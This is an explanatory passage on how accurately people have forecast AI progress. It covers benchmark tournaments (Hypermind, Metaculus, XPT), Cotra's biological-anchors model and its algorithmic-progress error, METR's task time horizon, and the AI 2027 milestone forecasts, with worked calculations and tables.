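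In 2023, AI Impacts added the harder task of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, by about 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems. If that claim holds up and settles the prize question, the 2050 estimate was about 24 years too late.

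Misses this large fit the long-run half of Amara's law better than anything else in the surveys. But a forecast of 2050 or 2066 could not yet have proved too early, and mathematics may be unusual. A computer can check many proofs automatically, so developers can train a system on a huge number of attempts without a person marking each one. A robot's laundry folding is harder to check. In 2016 researchers expected laundry folding in about 2022 and Putnam-level mathematics nearly thirty years later, but by 2022 they expected both in 2027.

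## Tournaments on benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

The surveys asked researchers when AI would be able to do something. Forecasting tournaments mostly ask what a score or other number will be on a fixed date, so they reveal errors in the predicted value rather than in the timing. They also pay forecasters for accuracy.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform where practised forecasters compete for prizes. Participants predicted the best score by any AI system on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four dates. With 60 to 70 participants,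 that came to about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 per question.

One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of free-response problems from high-school mathematics contests. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reports that computer science undergraduates solved 40% to 90% of them, while the best system in early 2021 solved about 7%. The other benchmarks were MMLU, the test of expert knowledge; Something Something v2, in which a system recognises actions in videos; and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system.

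| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, they had expected 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The actual score was 50.3%, which a straight line between those two forecasts reaches in late May 2025, so it came almost three years early.

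Google published Minerva, the model that set the MATH record, on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. One release can change the sign of the level error on a single date, but the date error would have been almost three years in either case.

Over a horizon of ten and a half months, these forecasters expected too little progress on three of the four benchmarks. This is the opposite of the short-run error described by Amara's law, in which people expect too much. Adding time for delays would have made their largest error worse.

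Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough. The pay was low, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant who later worked on *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result without that limit. But he was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, whose members could draw any distribution they liked. The MATH score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

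### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that they predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed most of his colleagues were more pessimistic than he was. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained them in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He spent an hour with his research group looking at each benchmark from several angles, rather than relying on a general impression of how hard the problems were, as he had before.

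For MATH, they first extrapolated the record, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month and would reach 85% by June 2023 at that pace. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first large gain, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of the old pace, which gives 71%. The group also listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as training it on more data or combining its attempts at a problem more cleverly. They could easily imagine a gain of 14 points and did not rule out 28.

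Steinhardt also estimated the chance of no significant progress on MATH. He counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. He lowered this to 12% to allow for work aimed specifically at mathematics. Finally, he moved his overall forecast slightly towards the Metaculus median of 74%.

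| | Record in July 2022 | Hypermind median | Steinhardt's median | Result in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | About 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | 83% | 86.4% |

His MMLU forecast took into account that Minerva was much better at the science questions than the system that held the overall record, which the Hypermind forecasters seem to have missed. Taking the better of the two systems in each subject would already have given 74.2%, more than Hypermind's median for a year later.

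The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too high a score on MATH and too low a score on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Sarma and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to track different types of forecaster separately, because machine learning researchers had improved by its second year while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

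Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had listed most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He had also overlooked that a new system could be worse than the old one in some respect. For example, the system that set the 2023 MATH record had seen far less specialised mathematical text than Minerva.

Two questions are too few to show that his method works. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both results fall in the middle half of the forecast distributions only a quarter of the time, and a forecaster whose distributions were much too wide would see this more often. The percentiles at which results fall reveal bias, but they don't show whether the forecasts were precise.

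### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed a much larger set of forecasts, which it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament had 111 questions with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy took Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed and recorded the percentile at which the result fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly from the 0th percentile to the 100th. They were spread evenly across all the questions together, but the errors differed by subject.

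| Subject | Example | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of language or image recognition | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Too much progress |
| Publications | New papers in one area of machine learning | Too many |
| Economic indicators | Stock-market value of technology companies | Slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

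These opposite errors cancelled out in the pooled results. They are good evidence that the direction of error depends on what people forecast, because the forecasts came from the same platform, with the same prizes, over the same few years. If the participants had simply been enthusiasts, they should have overestimated benchmark scores as well. The forecast horizon doesn't explain the difference either, unless the benchmark questions had much longer horizons.

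The pattern fits AI systems improving quickly on tests while their effects on the economy lag behind, but the evidence for the lag is weak. Some of the questions had little to do with AI. One asked about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and another asked for the number of papers in a six-month period, which may depend on conference deadlines. The largest misses on computing power came from a jump in chip prices, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. In the 2022 tournament described below, forecasts of computing inputs may prove far too low, since both superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million.

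Metaculus scores numerical forecasts with a log score. It compares the probability density that the forecaster placed on the true value with the density of a flat forecast, one that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely:

score = log₂ (forecast density at the true value ÷ flat density)

A flat forecast scores 0, and each doubling of the density at the true value adds 1. Suppose a question concerns a score between 0 and 100, and a forecaster spreads 90% of her probability evenly between 70 and 90 and the other 10% evenly over the rest. The flat density is 1% per point. Her density between 70 and 90 is 4.5% per point, so she would score 2.17 if the true value fell there. Elsewhere her density is 0.125% per point, and she would score −3.

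The tournament's average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. A forecaster who always used the pattern above, giving her favoured range a 90% chance, would average about 0.70 if results fell in that range 72% of the time, and 1.65 if they fell there 90% of the time. Vague forecasts can also produce a low average, so the score alone doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters were overconfident. But when they expected too much, they tended to be far off. The result was then more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, although well-calibrated forecasts would have four times as many results in the second range as in the first.

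The comparison with the rest of the site is somewhat unfair. A Metaculus employee pointed out that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual there. He also objected to reading much into only about 70% of the forecasts beating a flat one. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a flat forecast on only two-thirds of rolls, because the remaining rolls produce unlikely sums. Metaculus analyzed 152 AI questions from across the site and found that its forecasts clearly outperformed simple baselines.

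Prizes may have made forecasts less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few places, encouraged people to withhold information and distort their probabilities. Suppose everyone believes an event is 60% likely and only the winner gets paid. A forecaster who says 95% expects a worse score than if she said 60%, but she has a better chance of the prize because she will beat the crowd, rather than tie with it, if the event happens.

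Open Philanthropy found that accuracy did not change with the time between a question's closing and its answer. It mostly compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years, so the result doesn't show how accuracy changes over longer periods. The comparison also covered the size of the errors, not their direction. An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, had shown no bias, and a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The underestimation of benchmark scores may therefore be partly specific to 2021 to 2023, when language models improved unusually quickly.

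### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone could revise their forecasts again after more debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

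By mid-2025, 38 questions on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY, which appears in the table, tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
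|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In their first forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, and Minerva reached 50.3% while they were still forecasting. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later rounds, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Even so, the superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance to the score that AI systems later reached.

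The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, a dollar lower than the superforecasters' and less than half the actual cost. They also expected nearly twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did. In each field, the experts expected more of the technology they knew, which made their AI forecasts more accurate because AI advanced faster than either group predicted.

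Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The rules benefited from questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH in Steinhardt's contest.

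### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100, but this doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for distant questions. One possible reason is that 38 questions measure skill poorly, and random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else. Suppose the true correlation between skill and some long-run view is 0.4. If half of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill and the rest is luck, the observed correlation should be about 0.28, which would probably be detectable among 169 people. If only a tenth reflects skill, it should be about 0.13, which is easy to miss. The questions also covered a mix of subjects, and someone may score well by giving low probabilities to the use of nuclear weapons, which shows little about her understanding of AI.

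Another reason is that people with very different views of 2100 can make the same forecast for next year. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this in a separate project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. One side, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

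Bayes' rule limits how much reaching one milestone can raise a sceptic's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Her new estimate can't exceed her original probability of the catastrophe divided by her original probability of the milestone. If a sceptic at 0.12% gives a milestone a 30% chance of being reached by 2030, reaching it can raise her estimate to 0.4% at most, and that high only if she thought the catastrophe impossible without it. For her estimate to rise to 20%, she must have given the milestone no more than a 0.6% chance. Even a surprise as large as the Olympiad gold, to which the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, could raise her estimate only to about 5%. It could rise further only if she decided that her original probabilities had been badly made.

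Both sides can therefore see the same milestones reached, update correctly, and still disagree. Near-term milestones still help show whom to trust on similar near-term milestones. They help most with distant questions when the rival views gave clearly different probabilities beforehand. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The odds between the two groups would shift towards the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he doesn't.

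Questions about catastrophe itself will be even less informative by then. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If no catastrophe occurs, someone who said 1% would score only slightly worse than they do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new generation of tournaments, therefore calls for experiments with other ways of judging long-run claims, while still holding forecasters accountable for short-run accuracy.

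Combining forecasts is safer than choosing a forecaster. In the XPT, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. This result is for near-term questions, though, and on the AI benchmarks nearly everyone erred in the same direction, which a median can't correct.

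### How much the benchmark misses count

The tournaments contain fewer independent tests than questions. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT both include questions on MATH and MMLU, and scores on the two benchmarks tend to rise together. The XPT's experts gave the four AI results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probabilities that its superforecasters gave them. If the results were independent, an observer who had trusted both groups equally on AI should multiply these ratios and favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If all four came from one advance that the superforecasters had failed to foresee, they amount to about one observation, and the observer should favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

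The system that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote full proofs, which is harder than giving the short answers MATH requires. But all four tests were of language or mathematics between 2022 and 2025, so they give little reason to expect the same error in robotics, or in a period when language models improve more slowly. An analyst who reviewed the Metaculus tournament was about 80% confident that its forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He didn't assume this would continue, because he thought the forecasters had probably become more optimistic since.

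Outsiders also lacked information that some people had. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Some errors that look like poor judgment about technology may have come from not knowing results that already existed. Either cause matters equally to an official deciding what to prepare for, since public forecasts will also come from outsiders.

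Rules about tools can also change a result. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3% on MATH, above the XPT experts' median of 80% for 2024. People argued about whether the score counted. Human contestants may not use calculators, and many contest problems become much easier when a program can try a thousand possibilities. A clarification from early 2022 had excluded such tools, but it was in a comment below the Metaculus question.

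Goodhart's law is a further objection, since developers work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. It applies to some extent to MATH, because Minerva had additional training on mathematical text and the 2023 record came from a project devoted to mathematical reasoning. It applies less to MMLU, where GPT-4 set the record without training specifically for the test, although leaked questions may have helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found recent acceleration on three measures of AI progress but none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused their recent training on this kind of task, but it had too little data from before the change to be sure.

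The forecasts for MATH were still wrong, because a forecast of a benchmark score should account for developers' efforts to raise it. But if the score rose partly because developers targeted the test, a forecaster who had expected that score three years later has less reason to bring her predicted date for AGI forward by three years.

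## From a measured trend to a date, 2020 to 2025

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so nobody can extrapolate them as far as AGI. To date a distant milestone, forecasters need a quantity that can keep growing, such as the amount of computation that goes into training a model or the length of the tasks it can complete. They decide what level of that quantity the milestone requires and extend the trend until it gets there. If the quantity stands at *q* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches the required level *L* after

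*d* × log₂(*L*/*q*) months.

Russell and Norvig's chess forecast worked in a similar way, and they knew the required level because Kasparov had a rating. There is no equivalent rating for AGI, so forecasters have to guess *L*. Errors in this guess matter less than they might seem to, because the wait depends on the logarithm of *L*, and doubling *L* adds only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time *d*, by contrast, changes the whole wait by the same factor.

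### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were still "very much in flux", but the report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

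Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. To guess how many a transformative model would take, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She called the several possible answers biological anchors. Epoch AI lists them with the weight she gave each.

| What the estimate is based on | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
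|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network with short feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network with medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network with long feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

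"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This might be a second for guessing the next word, but months for running a business. Cotra's short range went up to about 17 minutes, the medium range from there to 12 days, and the long range from 12 days to 32 years. The longer the feedback takes, the more data the training needs. She called this the effective horizon length and considered it her largest source of uncertainty. (It has nothing to do with METR's task time horizon.)

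She then estimated when somebody could pay for that much computation. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three and a half years.

A simplified calculation combines these. Suppose the model needs 3 × 10³⁴ operations. In 2025, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶, too few by a factor of 75 million. Spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and operations per dollar by 1.32. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, they contribute another factor of 1.26 a year. The product is 2.35 a year, which would close the gap in 21 years, by 2046. But spending reaches its ceiling around 2042 and then grows only as fast as the economy, which moves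 the date to about 2048.

Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements and got an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The date depends heavily on the choice of anchor. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that the evolution anchor alone doesn't reach 50% until about 2090. With all the anchors, Cotra's median was 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

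Cotra thought her method would give too high a probability for the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could hold up a developer that could already afford the computation. She thought it would give too low a probability for the 2070s, because by then people would probably have found another way to reach the milestone. Amara's law implies the same two corrections, but she had a specific reason for each. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she couldn't tell which effect was larger, so she left the output unchanged.

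### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

In 2022, forecasters in the XPT answered questions about several of the quantities in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their answers with Cotra's.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
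| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model while keeping her anchors moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090. A companion post gives 2080, but 2090 fits better with the probabilities in both posts, which are about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Their spending forecasts account for most of the difference. Many of the forecasters had estimated the cost of the largest training run at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor. Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at $60 million, which already exceeded their forecast for 2024.

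The questions don't match perfectly. For example, Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get on chips, while the XPT question was about retail prices. But the spending forecasts err in the same direction as the superforecasters' forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. The exception is algorithmic progress, where the superforecasters expected faster improvement than Cotra did.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which doesn't use biology, is also sensitive to its inputs. It estimates the required computation from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's performance improves with more computation. Hadshar reports a median of 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with those of the XPT's experts and 2065 with those of the XPT's superforecasters.

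Few superforecasters would have accepted these models. A survey after the tournament defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year, and they gave a 3.75% chance of that happening before 2070. Cotra's model, run with their own inputs, implied a chance about nine times as high. Yet Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that they expected "advanced AI" by 2060. That milestone required a single system to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who were trying to expose it as a machine. As in the surveys of researchers, the forecast date differed by decades depending on how the milestone was worded.

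### The input that failed

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with what has happened since 2020. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she did not account for developers training each model for longer. Her big error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI estimates about 200%. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, therefore grew by a factor of nearly 11 a year instead of about 2.5.

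Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 model, and found that the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two years or more, reasoning that researchers had been able to work directly on a narrow test but couldn't do the same for a transformative model that didn't exist. This moved the estimate in the wrong direction, though her argument was sensible. Later research found that the pace of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one.

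The table repeats the simplified calculation, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress. It leaves out Cotra's limits on the total gain from algorithms.

| Gain from algorithms | Year in which 3 × 10³⁴ operations become affordable |
|---|---|
| 1.26 times a year (halving every 3 years) | 2048 |
| 1.68 times a year (halving every 16 months) | 2040 |
| 3 times a year (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2035 |

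The allowance for difficulties that the study might have missed added about eight years to the forecast, and relying on the study at all added another five. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on the other main parts of the model.

Later models kept the method and added a feedback loop. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, as described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), splits AI research into many tasks. As AI systems automate more of these tasks, research speeds up and the remaining ones are automated sooner. This feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer growth figures, which moved the date to 2030.

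Cotra's stated uncertainty should have covered an error like this, but her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had pointed out in an earlier review, is that the model used single values for how fast algorithms and prices would change, when it should have used ranges that could change over time.

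People disagree about whether one bad input explains the error in Cotra's forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Scott Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, since only one study measured what she needed. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. So in 2020, a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date, but this doesn't show why she didn't choose that version.

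*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the method. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Such an estimate fails if one factor has no connection to the answer. The evolution anchor treats the average animal ancestor as having a nematode's nervous system, and the essay argues that anyone willing to use such a number had reason to distrust the others. It also says Cotra did not foresee that, from 2024, models would improve by computing for longer when answering a question, as well as through more training. One commenter replied that the longer computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it matters less than the growth in training.

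Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. This answers the complaint about the result but not the one about the reasoning. Forecasters can't yet score the 2050 date because AGI has not arrived, but they can score the rate of algorithmic progress and should have been checking it from 2021 onwards.

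### The task time horizon

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which gave forecasters a measure based on what models can do. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, then ran models released since 2019 on the same tasks.

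Models fail more often as tasks get longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is exactly 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% task time horizon. For example, with *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model completes 65% of six-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 2.4 hours. In the METR data, too, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

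The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. A model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and it can still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes. The people METR timed were new to the code, so an employee who knew it would often have been much faster.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of the best model against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It doubled faster in the most recent part of the record, but that estimate is based on fewer models.

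### From 12 hours to a month

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A forecaster might think that AI will be able to do most software projects once the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. The table gives the dates when the horizon would reach a week, a month and a year of work at three speeds. The first two speeds are METR's estimates from data since 2024 and since 2023, and the third is close to the pace since 2019, when the horizon doubled about every seven months.

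| Required horizon | Doublings | 89 days each | 131 days each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | April 2030 |

For a month-long horizon, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 15 months. At the middle doubling time, requiring a year-long horizon instead of a month-long one also adds 15 months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about ten months, because the 80% horizon is a fifth as long and takes 2.3 more doublings to reach the same length.

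The shape of the curve can matter as much. If the first doubling takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a month in December 2027 instead of April 2028, and a year in February 2029 instead of April 2030. The gap between the two dates grows as the required horizon gets longer.

The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66. That range spans 3.6 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a month. At 131 days per doubling, the month-long milestone would arrive in July 2026 if the true horizon were 66 hours, and in November 2027 if it were 5.3 hours.

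The interval is wide because METR had almost run out of difficult tasks. It had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Two of the three dates in the table for a 40-hour horizon had passed by October 2026, but nobody could check them properly because of this limit.

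In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A month later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She had based the January forecast on the long-term trend, with a small increase in case progress had sped up. She now thought she had underestimated how much progress would happen in less than a year.

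One possible replacement for the task time horizon is the "expenditure horizon", which METR (2026) defines as the budget above which people become better value than AI agents. In a contest to train a small language model faster, each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After more than $10,000 of runs by AI agents, METR estimated the agents' expenditure horizon at between $0 and $3,000. These results are preliminary, but a budget has no natural upper limit and includes the cost of the AI system, which the task time horizon leaves out.

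### Whether long tasks are many short ones

An AI may not need a year-long horizon to do a year's work if that work is a series of shorter tasks. Cotra points out that splitting up an hour of debugging is hopeless, because each step depends on the last. A day's programming is somewhat easier to divide. A month-long project often goes better when someone writes a plan and gives the pieces to different people, and projects that take several years of labour are nearly always done this way.

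If this holds for AI agents, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to sustain a project of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. The measured horizon would then start to grow faster than exponentially, since going from one month to two would take fewer new abilities than going from one hour to two. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to do it. For short tasks, that is about as long as one person would take, but for long tasks it can be far less.

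The weak point of the argument is reliability. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours each, all of which have to work. If an agent gets each piece right 90% of the time, all 25 succeed only 7% of the time. If it gets each piece right 99% of the time, all 25 succeed 78% of the time. Agents can make up for failures by checking their work and trying again. With perfect checking, even an agent that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts per piece on average, provided it doesn't keep failing for the same reason. So the argument depends on whether errors show up when each piece is finished or only when someone puts the pieces together.

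Cotra doubts that the idea will fully work. People benefit from understanding a whole project in ways that a list of tickets doesn't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. She still gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and wrote that she saw no solid trend ruling it out.

### The milestones and methods of AI 2027

*AI 2027* used the METR trend as one of two ways to date its first milestone. The scenario's four milestones come within ten months of one another.

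| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
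| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The last three follow so quickly because each system speeds up the research that leads to the next. The authors guessed that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast as human researchers alone would, and that superhuman researchers would make it about 25 times as fast. At five times the speed, a step that would have taken people two years takes about five months. The scenario therefore depends heavily on when the superhuman coder arrives, and Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the main forecast of that date.

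Their first method, horizon extension, started from the longest tasks that the best model of early 2025 could complete 80% of the time, which took people about 15 minutes. The forecasters chose widely different horizons that a superhuman coder would need. They also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, partly because of the argument about splitting long tasks. The table shows a simplified version of the method, starting in March 2025 with a first doubling that takes four and a half months.

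| Required horizon at 80% success | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared models with human experts. The forecasters estimated when models would reach the top of this benchmark, then listed what would still separate such a model from a superhuman coder. The model would have to handle longer projects and larger codebases, work without a score to track its progress, manage several projects at once, and become fast and cheap enough. The last gap covered unforeseen difficulties. The forecasters estimated how long each gap would take to close, with a wide range for each.

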